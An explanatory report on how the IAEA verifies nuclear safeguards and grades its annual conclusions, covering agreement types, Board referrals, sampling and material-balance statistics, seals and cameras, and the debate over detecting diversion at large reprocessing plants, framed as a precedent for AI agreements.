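# IAEA Safeguards Conclusions: Graded Findings on Nuclear Compliance and Their Use for AI Agreements

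## What the IAEA inspects and to whom it reports

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. States set it up in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to keep nuclear material out of weapons. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and analysis that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each year, the agency's staff report what they could conclude about each country. For some countries, this safeguards conclusion is that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For others, it covers only the material that the government declared, and for a few, the staff draw no conclusion. Governments negotiating an international agreement on AI would have to decide how its inspectors should report, and the IAEA is an obvious precedent to study because it has published its findings for more than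 four decades.

Nuclear material here means uranium, thorium and plutonium. Safeguards do not cover other radioactive substances, such as the cobalt in a hospital's radiotherapy machine. The IAEA counts nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state could make one nuclear explosive. In a 2024 brochure, the IAEA reported that 235,939 significant quantities and 1,367 facilities and other locations were under safeguards in 2023.

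The agency compares an inspector's basic job to a bank audit. The inspector checks the plant's records against the state's reports and then verifies that the material is physically there. Between visits, seals and cameras give the agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and how much there is. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

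### The duty to declare

Most states are subject to these inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty treats China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member has promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires it to accept IAEA safeguards as a check on that promise.

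The IAEA is not a party to the treaty, so each of these states concludes its own comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) with the agency. All of these agreements follow the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. The state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere else, solely to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The state submits an initial report on the material it holds and then keeps it up to date, and the IAEA verifies the initial report and the updates.

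Verifying such a list means checking that what the state declared is true (correctness) and that it declared everything it had to (completeness). Suppose a government reports forty drums of uranium oxide at a fuel plant, with their weights and enrichment. Inspectors test correctness by counting and weighing the drums and measuring their contents. If the government also keeps a forty-first drum in a shed it has never mentioned, its report is incomplete even if every entry is accurate. Checking the forty declared drums, however carefully, will not reveal the other one unless something about them indicates that it exists.

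### Why checking declarations proved insufficient

Until 1991 the IAEA put most of its effort into declared nuclear material. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues stress in *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, that this was a matter of practice, not law. The agreements had always given the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards covered all the nuclear material in a country.

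After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq was an NPT member with a CSA, and the agency had inspected its declared material for years without raising an alarm. The usual account, given by both Hibbs and colleagues and the IAEA, is that safeguards on declared material had worked and that the weakness was in the search for what Iraq had not declared. This is broadly right but slightly too generous to the old system, because by the IAEA's own description Iraq had concealed part of the effort within its declared nuclear programme. At the Tuwaitha research centre, inspectors visited the declared reactors while undeclared work went on in other buildings.

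The agency publicly admitted this gap in its annual statement for 1991, which Hibbs and colleagues quote. It warned that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared facilities.

North Korea posed a different version of the problem. Its CSA took effect in 1992, and its initial report listed about 90 grams of plutonium, which the government said came from a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples instead indicated several rounds of plutonium separation, and so perhaps undeclared plutonium. The government refused access to two sites that might have settled the matter. The evidence of incompleteness came from the declared material itself, which is one reason the two tests are less separate in practice than the example of the drums suggests.

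Although South Africa's government cooperated, inspectors still needed a lot of work to establish whether its list of nuclear material was complete. The country joined the NPT in 1991, and in March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors worked back through years of operating records from the country's enrichment plant to judge whether it had listed all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

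The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, responded in stages. Between 1991 and 1993, it asked the Director General to verify that states' declarations were correct and complete, and it approved some first measures, such as obtaining design information about nuclear plants earlier (IAEA, 2013). At the end of 1993, the agency began a larger reform called Programme 93+2, whose planners sorted their proposals by the legal authority each one needed. Under agreements already in force, the IAEA could use satellite imagery and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe dust from surfaces and a laboratory tests it for traces of nuclear work. It needed further consent from a state to enter other buildings on a nuclear site or to obtain declarations about nuclear-related research. In May 1997, the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol for the measures that required this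 consent.

A state that brings an Additional Protocol (AP) into force reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and lets inspectors in to check. It gives them short-notice access to all buildings on a site. It also reports its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and describes fuel-cycle research, even if it involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may collect environmental samples outside the declared locations when the agency thinks it necessary.

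The Additional Protocol (AP) did not create a new duty to make complete declarations. The IAEA maintains in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) that a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) already gives it the authority to verify that declarations are both correct and complete, but that its tools under a CSA are limited. A government that declines the AP therefore owes the same full declaration as one that accepts it, but inspectors have fewer ways to check it. This explains much of the difference between the agency's stronger and weaker conclusions.

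### The four legal situations, and a lighter regime for small holders

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 had both a CSA and an AP, and another 45 had only a CSA. States choose whether to conclude an AP, but a state with a CSA that concludes one must accept every provision of the model text.

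India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and have item-specific agreements. These date from the 1960s, when governments that had received reactors or fuel under cooperation deals with other countries asked the IAEA to apply safeguards to them. The agency checks only the facilities, material and other items listed in the agreement. The state may not use those items to further any military purpose. This is stricter than a CSA, which bars nuclear explosives but allows military uses such as submarine fuel. India also has an AP in force. States without a CSA can choose which measures in the model text to accept.

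Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to open their own plants to inspection, so the IAEA inspects them under voluntary offer agreements. Each state notifies the agency of some or all of its civilian facilities, and the agency selects a few for safeguards. The state may later withdraw material from safeguards on the agreement's terms. All five also have additional protocols. A favourable conclusion about any of these states, or about India, Israel or Pakistan, covers only selected facilities and items, not any weapons programme.

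A few NPT members have taken decades to conclude the CSA that Article III requires. Three still had none in force in mid-2025. The EU (2026) noted in a statement to the Board that Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, which leaves at most one member without a CSA in force.

Many countries with a CSA have little or no nuclear material, and the IAEA offers them a small quantities protocol (SQP). The original standard text, from 1974, suspends most of the agreement's working procedures, including the state's duty to send an initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out verification in the country. The IAEA in effect has to rely on the government's own statement that it holds too little material to be worth inspecting.

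In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness and approved a revised text. Under the revision, a state must send the initial report, and inspectors regain the right to verify it and to make special inspections outside the normal routine. A state that has or plans a nuclear facility no longer qualifies. But the Board could not change agreements already in force without each government's consent. In 2020 the Director General, Rafael Mariano Grossi, was still asking 31 states to amend or rescind the old text. By June 2025, 13 states still had it, and the IAEA now draws no conclusion for them. Another 86 had the revised text. These 99 states are more than half of the 183 with CSAs, so the lighter regime covers most of these countries, though certainly not most of the nuclear material.

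### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, judges the evidence. Its Department of Safeguards employs almost 850 people, including over 275 inspectors. For each country, a group of specialists called the state evaluation group brings together the government's reports, the findings of inspectors and laboratories, and information from open sources. Other governments sometimes volunteer information, which the IAEA describes as a very small part of the whole. When the information is inconsistent, the staff raise the discrepancy with the state. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must have done enough safeguards work and dealt with such discrepancies before it can reach a conclusion about a country.

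The Director General, who heads the Secretariat, reports the results to the Board, usually once a year but sooner in serious cases. For instance, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) went to the Board in February and, in parallel, to the United Nations Security Council.

The Board's members are governments, represented by diplomats who do not redo the technical evaluation. Only the Board can determine that a state is in non-compliance, meaning that the state has breached its safeguards agreement. The agency's Statute then requires the Board to report the matter to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

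On 1 September 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran was still refusing to engage with it and that it could not verify the status of certain facilities and the material in them. Eight days later its Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. The Council decides how to respond to such a referral. A similar one in 2006 led to binding demands and then to sanctions, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) rates Council action as unlikely this time because Russia and China voted against the referral.

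### The restricted report and the published statement

The Secretariat reports to the Board each year in the Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR). Only governments receive the full report. The SIR for 2019, dated 29 April 2020, is marked "Restricted Distribution" on its cover, although a copy later appeared on the blog Arms Control Law. In that report, the Director General invites the Board to take note of the report and to authorise the release of its opening parts. Taking note does not mean approving. The conclusions remain the Secretariat's own, and no Board vote makes them stronger or weaker. The Board handled the SIR for 2025 in the same way at its meeting of 8 to 12 June 2026.

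The Safeguards Statement matters most to outsiders, though it takes up less than two of the more than ninety pages in the IAEA's report for 2019. It gives the year's findings and conclusions in standard sentences. Hibbs and colleagues write that the agency has published such a statement regularly since 1979, but that the early ones treated all safeguarded material together, whatever agreement it came under. The Secretariat has grouped its conclusions by type of agreement and by whether the state is implementing an AP only since the SIR for 2003.

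The Board releases the Statement with a background section that explains the legal terms and lists the agreements each state has in force. The remaining chapters stay restricted. In the SIR for 2019, they cover the difficulties inspectors had obtaining information and access, the estimated cost of safeguards in each state, and tables of inspection activity by country. Readers outside government can therefore learn what the Secretariat concluded and on what general grounds, but they see little of the evidence for any single country.

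## The annual conclusions, from the broadest to none

The Secretariat covers about 190 countries in under two pages by sorting them into groups and giving every country in a group the same finding and the same conclusion. The background section then lists the members of each group and includes longer explanations for countries that need them, such as Iran and Syria.

### A finding, then a conclusion

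The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* shows this pattern. For 74 states with both a CSA and an AP, the Secretariat found "no indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful ...", no indication that anyone had secretly produced or processed nuclear material at a declared site, and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in each country. On this basis, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

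At the fuel plant with forty declared drums, taking one for a weapon would be diversion. Running unreported uranium through the plant at night would be undeclared processing at a declared site. The forty-first drum, in the shed, is undeclared material. The Secretariat can conclude that all the country's material stayed in peaceful use only if it has found no sign of any of these. It calls this finding the broader conclusion in the background section.

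The finding is that the agency saw no sign of a problem in the evidence it evaluated, while the conclusion is about the material itself. To draw the conclusion from the finding, the Secretariat has to assume that it looked hard enough, and in the right places, to detect a problem if there was one, because it would also have seen no sign if it had not looked.

The old small quantities protocols (SQPs) cast doubt on that assumption. At the end of 2023, 21 states still had the 1974 text, so inspectors could not check anything there. All 21 still received a finding of no indication of diversion and a favourable conclusion about their declared material. In a footnote to the same Statement, the Secretariat conceded that the old text significantly affected its ability to draw a "credible and soundly-based" conclusion, and it announced that it would stop drawing one for these states. It had decided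 that finding nothing there was not enough to support a conclusion, and it cited no new evidence about Samoa or Bhutan.

### The narrower conclusions

The declared-material conclusion, that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", differs from the broader one only in the word "declared". The Secretariat draws it for two groups of states. The first group has an AP, but the Secretariat has not finished checking for undeclared material, so it adds that its evaluations on that point "remained ongoing". The second group has no AP, and the Secretariat omits that sentence.

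A state can receive the declared-material conclusion for either of two reasons, and the conclusion does not show which one applies. In 2023 Mexico and Thailand were waiting for the Secretariat to complete an evaluation. Argentina and Brazil had no Additional Protocol (AP), so this conclusion was the most they could receive.

For the five nuclear-weapon states, which may take material out of safeguards, the Secretariat looks for "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards" rather than diversion. It concludes that the material in selected facilities either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. In the background to the 2023 Statement, the Secretariat noted that France, Russia and the United Kingdom had withdrawn nothing from the selected facilities that year, which suggests that China and the United States had withdrawn some.

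For India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA concludes that the "nuclear material, facilities or other items to which safeguards had been applied" stayed in peaceful activities. This finding covers "misuse" as well as diversion, because a state could misuse a listed facility without diverting any uranium.

The Secretariat stated that it "could not draw any safeguards conclusions" for the NPT members that had no CSA in force.

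### The figures for 2025 and 2024

The 2025 results are from 原子力規制庁's *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), a notice from the secretariat of Japan's nuclear regulator. The 2024 figures, in brackets, are from the IAEA's annual report for that year.

| Legal basis | Finding | Conclusion | Number of states, 2025 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA and AP | No indication of diversion, of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 (75) |
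| CSA and AP | No indication of diversion or of undeclared production or processing at declared sites; evaluation of undeclared material and activities still under way | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 (61) |
| CSA and AP, with an original SQP | None | No conclusion | 0 (1) |
| CSA only | No indication of diversion or of undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 (31) |
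| CSA only: Iran in 2025 | No indication of diversion at facilities that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect | Declared material at those facilities remained in peaceful activities; no conclusion on material at some of the facilities that the attacks did affect | 1 (0) |
| CSA only, with an original SQP | None | No conclusion | 11 (14) |
| Voluntary offer agreement and AP | No indication of undeclared withdrawal from safeguards | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows | 5 (5) |
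| Item-specific agreement | No indication of diversion of the material or misuse of the items under safeguards | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 (3) |
| NPT party without a CSA in force | None | No conclusion | 3 (3) |
| North Korea: CSA, but no inspections | None | No conclusion | Counted apart |

In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, leaving out North Korea and the three NPT members without a CSA. It reached a conclusion for 179 of them, counting Iran's partial one. For 2024 the total was 175. Taiwan also receives the broader conclusion, but the IAEA mentions it in a footnote and does not count it as a state.

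The broader conclusion is the best known of these results, but the declared-material conclusion is more common. Of the 182 states with a CSA in 2025, 95 received the declared-material conclusion in full and 75 received the broader conclusion.

The totals have changed little in recent years, and most of the changes came from new or amended agreements. The IAEA reported that Morocco received the broader conclusion for the first time in 2024, raising the number of states with that conclusion from 74 to 75. Timor-Leste brought a CSA and an AP into force that year and so was no longer among the NPT members with no conclusion. Four states replaced their old SQPs with the revised text, and Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave theirs up. That left 15 of the original 21 when the agency stopped drawing conclusions for states with old SQPs. In 2025 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought an AP into force,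 as the EU noted in its statement to the Board, and the number of states without a conclusion because of an old SQP fell to 11.

Only two of the visible changes depended on what the agency could establish about a country's nuclear material, though net totals can hide movements that cancel out. Morocco moved up because the Secretariat completed its evaluation. Iran's conclusion narrowed because inspectors could not verify material at facilities that had come under military attack.

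### Why the conclusions do not form one ladder

Among states that have both a CSA and an AP, the conclusions form a rough ranking, but the table as a whole does not rank states by how well they behave. Each year's conclusion covers only that year, so a state can move up, as Morocco did, or stay where it is, as Japan has by receiving the broader conclusion every year since 2003.

A state can also lose the broader conclusion, though this does not necessarily mean its conduct has worsened. The IAEA has been unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine since 2020, according to *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明*, a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The EU attributed the latest result to conditions outside Ukraine's control, which kept inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. It added that the IAEA had found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern.

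The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only for states that have both a CSA and an AP in force. Brazil has no AP in force, so it would still receive the declared-material conclusion even if it kept flawless accounts and answered every question within a day. The Secretariat also watches for signs of undeclared material in such countries and would have to reflect any it found in the Statement. But it says that without the AP's measures it cannot give "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared material.

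For 2023, the IAEA drew different conclusions for two parts of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. It drew the broader conclusion for the European part, which has an AP, and only the declared-material conclusion for Aruba, Curaçao and the kingdom's other Caribbean islands, which come under a separate CSA without an AP. New Zealand's broader conclusion likewise left out the Cook Islands and Niue, because New Zealand's AP does not cover them. The lack of a broader conclusion for Niue is therefore not evidence that it is a greater nuclear risk than New Zealand.

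A defender of the system could reply that refusing an AP is itself a form of conduct, since governments can make themselves eligible for a broader conclusion by bringing one into force. The EU describes a CSA together with an AP as the "current verification standard" under the NPT. This argument carries some weight against a government with a large nuclear programme that has had decades to sign. It is weaker as a general reading of the table, because a state that declines an AP breaks no rule. In 2023 the states without one in force ranged from Nauru and San Marino to Egypt, Iran and Syria. The declared-material conclusion alone does not show whether a government wants to keep inspectors out or has simply not completed the process.

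The five nuclear-weapon states fall outside this ranking. In 2023 the IAEA applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across them. When choosing a facility, the agency considers whether an inspection would meet the state's obligations under some other agreement, whether its staff would gain experience with new methods or equipment, and whether checking material before export would save money in the country that receives it. Detecting diversion is not prominent among its published reasons. These are sensible uses of a limited budget, but the facilities chosen are not a sample from which to judge China's or Russia's nuclear activities as a whole. A favourable conclusion about such a facility can't be ranked against Brazil's declared-material conclusion, because it covers only the selected facility.

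The states at the bottom of the table, which received no conclusion, differ widely. They include small countries with outdated protocols, NPT members that never brought a CSA into force, and North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and has not let inspectors verify anything since 2009. The IAEA distinguishes North Korea by leaving it out of the totals and explaining why in a footnote, but North Korea and Dominica both receive no conclusion.

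The conclusions do not rank states by good behaviour, so a state with unresolved questions can receive one when another state receives none. One of the 15 states with an old SQP in 2024 also had an AP, and the IAEA's lists show by elimination that it was Kyrgyzstan. The IAEA drew no conclusion for Kyrgyzstan that year. It drew the declared-material conclusion for Iran, although questions about undeclared material there were still unresolved. Inspectors had the right to check Iran's declared material and did so, while Kyrgyzstan's old SQP suspended their right to check anything.

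A state's agreements therefore set the broadest conclusion the Secretariat can draw, and the evidence from the year's inspections and evaluations determines whether it can draw that conclusion. The government's conduct matters because it affects the evidence, for instance when officials provide records or refuse access. War can also affect the evidence, as in Ukraine.

### No conclusion of breach

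No standard conclusion states that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The findings all take the form "no indication of", and the Secretariat has no standard wording for a year in which it does find an indication. Its language about the NPT members without a CSA is especially mild. Article III of the NPT requires them to have one, but the Secretariat writes only that they "had yet to bring into force" such an agreement.

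The Secretariat still reports problems in the background section. For 2023 it described the continuation of North Korea's nuclear programme as "a clear violation of relevant United Nations Security Council resolutions". It also wrote that Iran had to resolve the outstanding safeguards issues before the agency could give assurance that the country's programme was exclusively peaceful. Neither remark changed the formal result. North Korea would have received no conclusion anyway, because inspectors could not work there, and Iran received the declared-material conclusion.

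A state can receive a favorable formal conclusion without a clean record, as Syria did. The IAEA considers it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in 2007 was a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance over it. In 2023 inspectors verified the nuclear material at a small research reactor near Damascus, and the Secretariat found no indication of diversion. It concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, using the same wording as for Brazil.

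The two judgements about Syria do not contradict each other, because the suspected reactor was never declared. But a reader who took the 2023 conclusion to mean that Syria had met all its safeguards obligations would be badly misled. The background section gives enough detail to prevent that mistake, but only for readers who continue past the first two pages.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. The Statement for 2024 came out the same month, and according to the IAEA's figures for 2024, Iran was among the 31 states that received the declared-material conclusion. Here too the Board's finding was about undeclared material, which that conclusion does not cover.

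The Secretariat went a little further in its reporting on Iran for 2025. The Japanese regulator records a "proliferation concern" alongside the missing part of the conclusion. According to the EU, the Secretariat's full report described the agency's inability to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium as a matter of both proliferation concern and Iran's compliance with its agreement. With that wording, the Secretariat put the question of compliance to the Board without answering it.

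The Board responded by adopting a resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In the preamble, the Board noted that the agency had been unable to draw a conclusion about previously declared material in Iran. In the operative part, it recalled its finding of the previous year that Iran's failures "constitute non-compliance with its obligations", and regretted that Iran had not remedied them.

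## Finding no diversion of declared material

The Secretariat can draw either the broader or the narrower conclusion for a state with a CSA only if it finds no indication that anyone diverted the material the state declared. This finding rests mainly on bookkeeping and measurement. Safeguards have changed a good deal since Iraq, but the IAEA (2014) assured its Board that accounting for nuclear material and checking the accounts in the field would stay "at the core" of the work.

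The current edition of the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary*, from 2022, defines diversion under a CSA as removing material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors can therefore suspect diversion without finding a bomb workshop or proving that a government wants one.

### How much material, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around the significant quantity, which is larger than the amount of metal in a finished bomb because it allows for losses in processing. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For high enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% or 125 kg enriched to 20%. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in nearly two tonnes of typical reactor fuel.

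Inspectors also have to notice a diversion early enough for other governments to react. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the process. These estimates, called conversion times, are in the glossary. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the agency's timeliness goals, its targets for how soon it should detect the loss of one significant quantity.

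| Declared material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium or high enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

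The IAEA still uses the one-month goal, and cited it in a July 2025 letter telling Iran that verification of its high enriched uranium was overdue. The goals guide how often and how thoroughly inspectors check, but they do not guarantee a warning in time. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could shape it into bomb parts well before the month was up, although it would still have to assemble the weapon. The agency may lengthen the intervals in states that have received the broader conclusion.

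The IAEA has not always met its goals. Its Safeguards Implementation Report for 2000 covered 276 facilities with plutonium or high enriched uranium. The agency fully met its quantity goal in 88% of cases and its timeliness goals at 85% of facilities, according to figures from the report cited by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2017).

### From the plant's design to its accounts

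The checks begin with a facility's design. A government must send preliminary information on a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and fuller details as the design develops. These details include the layout, the form and quantity of the nuclear material, its route through the building and how the operator will measure it. Inspectors compare this information with the finished plant and return periodically to look for changes, because an undeclared pipe out of a tank would let material bypass the measurements at the declared outlet.

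The agency uses the facility's design to divide it into material balance areas. For each area, the operator records all material that enters, leaves or is held inside. The state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's books and the plant's operating data. Staff in Vienna match every reported shipment, including those between countries, against a receipt, so a government that claims to have exported a cylinder of uranium needs a recipient that reports receiving it.

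The operator takes a physical inventory, typically once a year, by listing and measuring all the material on hand. Inspectors arrive at the same time or soon afterwards and check the list against the material. They also carry out interim inspections to meet the timeliness goals.

A government could try to cheat by lending material from one plant to another just before an inspection, so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this, the IAEA can inspect both plants at once. At fuel fabrication plants, it can instead inspect at short notice on random dates. The operator files data daily in a secure electronic mailbox, so it has already committed to its figures when the inspectors arrive.

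### Counting, weighing and sampling

Reactors and fuel stores hold their material as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count and identify by serial number. Inspectors then test whether an item's contents match its label, which they can do with radiation detectors without opening it. Spent fuel under water gives off a blue glow that a dummy assembly would lack. For the most exact results, inspectors send small samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna for chemical analysis. The IAEA reports that they collected 565 samples of nuclear material in 2023.

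Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they sample. Suppose a store holds 200 canisters, each containing 2 kg of plutonium according to the operator. Someone who wants 8 kg could empty four of them and leave the books unchanged. If inspectors measure n canisters chosen at random, they miss any particular empty one with probability 1 − n/200, and they miss all four with a probability of roughly (1 − n/200)^4. The agency decides what chance of missing the diversion it will accept, sets the expression equal to that chance and solves for n. The general formula in the glossary is:

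n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where D = M/x

N is the number of items, β the accepted chance of a miss, M the amount that inspectors want to be able to detect and x the content of one item. D is then the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty, rounded up to a whole number. Here D is 8/2 = 4. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1:

n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 200 × 0.438 = 87.5, so 88 canisters

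A 50% chance requires measuring 32 canisters, and a 20% chance requires measuring 11. These three probabilities are the agency's common "high", "medium" and "low" verification levels. The high level takes eight times as many measurements as the low level, which helps explain why the agency does not use it everywhere.

A low detection probability is more effective than it looks if inspections are repeated. If the four canisters stayed empty and inspectors drew a fresh random sample of 11 every month, the diverter's chance of escaping detection for a whole year would be 0.8^12, or about 7%. But there would still be an 80% chance that nobody noticed the missing plutonium in the first month, which is the month that matters for unirradiated plutonium.

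The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a canister with missing plutonium when they measure it. A diverter might instead take 40 grams from each of the 200 canisters. That also yields 8 kg, but every canister would still hold 98% of its declared plutonium and would pass a simple radiation test. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods, from quick checks on many items for material that is wholly or mostly missing to slow, precise measurements on a few for small shortfalls. The real chance of detection depends on both the sampling and the instruments, and can be lower than the nominal 90%.

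How much inspection work counts as adequate also depends directly on the official significant quantity. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* presents a criticism from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. If inspectors had to detect the loss of 1 kg from the same store, a diverter would need to take only one canister, and inspectors would have to measure 180 of the 200 for a 90% chance of detection.

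### Seals and cameras

To avoid measuring a canister again, inspectors seal it, or the door of the store, and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recordings show nobody removing anything, the earlier measurement still holds. This is how the agency keeps continuity of knowledge while its inspectors are away.

A seal shows whether a container has been tampered with but does not lock it. It helps only if the container has no other way in, so inspectors examine the container and the attachment as well as the seal. Some seals electronically log every opening and closing. Others are wire loops with unique markings, which the agency checks on site or in Vienna. Where material would be difficult to remeasure, as with spent fuel in a welded cask, the agency normally applies two independent devices so that it still has a record if one fails. It also uses unattended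 radiation detectors, for example to count fuel bundles as they leave a reactor. In 2023 it monitored 165 facilities remotely.

A broken seal or a gap in the video does not show that material is missing. A worker may have cut the seal's wire by accident, or a power failure may have stopped the camera. The agency settles such cases by measuring the material again. When it can't get to the material, as at the Iranian plants hit in June 2025, the gap in its record remains.

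### When the figures disagree

In IAEA terms, a discrepancy is an inconsistency within the records or between the records and what inspectors see. Most possible causes are innocent, such as a copying error or a badly calibrated scale. Inspectors ask for an explanation, correct the records if it is sound, and may draw a further sample if some items prove defective. If nobody finds an innocent explanation, the agency may determine that declared material is missing.

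More serious problems count as possible anomalies. The agency's examples include refusal of access, tampering with its equipment, unreported changes to a plant and a significant difference in the inventory. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA classed any discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly. The 2022 edition instead refers to a "significant inventory difference" arising from a statistical evaluation. This leaves more to staff judgement, though a fixed limit of 8 kg would be little use at some plants.

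### Material unaccounted for

Those plants handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium, are the hardest case. There are no serial numbers on a solution. Some of it clings to pipes and some leaves with the waste, and every measurement carries an error. The operator's books and the physical inventory almost never agree exactly, and the difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

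MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. The books then show 600 kg. If the operator measures only 560 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg, enough for five nuclear explosives by the IAEA's measure.

A MUF of 40 kg of plutonium would be alarming at a fuel store, where items can be counted and the MUF should be zero, but it would be unremarkable at a large reprocessing plant. The IAEA's standard for the expected error in a plutonium reprocessing plant's balance is 1%, as one standard deviation. For a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A difference of 40 kg is half a standard deviation, and a plant with no diversion would report one at least that large, in either direction, in more than half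 of all years.

The agency therefore needs a threshold above which it treats a shortfall as suspicious. Assume it will accept a false alarm in 5% of the years in which nothing is missing. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A true loss of exactly 132 kg would trip the alarm only half the time, because measurement error would push the reported figure below the threshold as often as above it. To have a 95% chance of detection, the true loss must lie another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

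(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. In practice, inspectors could not tell from the annual balance whether one bomb's worth of plutonium was missing. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1%, the example in the glossary, would raise the detectable loss to about 318 kg.

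Accounting error seems to be a smaller problem at uranium fuel plants. A plant that processes 500 tonnes of 4% enriched uranium a year handles 20,000 kg of uranium-235. The expected error for such plants is 0.3%, or 60 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. The material is also much further from use in a weapon than plutonium is. The difficulty is mainly at the few plants that process plutonium by the tonne.

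The way a diverter hides a theft also depends on whether the material is in canisters or in solution. In the store, the diverter makes a false entry in the books, which inspectors can expose by measuring the right canister. At the reprocessing plant, the diverter can let the books show the shortfall, without falsifying anything, and rely on others to attribute it to measurement error.

### The dispute over large plants

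Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990 in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group. Lyman, then a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts it and agrees with Miller. Miller applied the same formula to Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He estimated that an annual balance could reveal a loss of plutonium with 95% confidence only if the loss exceeded 246 kg. Miller believed the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at plants of this kind.

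According to Lyman, the IAEA used to work with a relaxed target, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements at a given plant could realistically detect. It dropped the term from its revised inspection criteria of 1991. The agency may have wanted a stricter standard, but Lyman suspects that it may have wanted to hide an embarrassing number.

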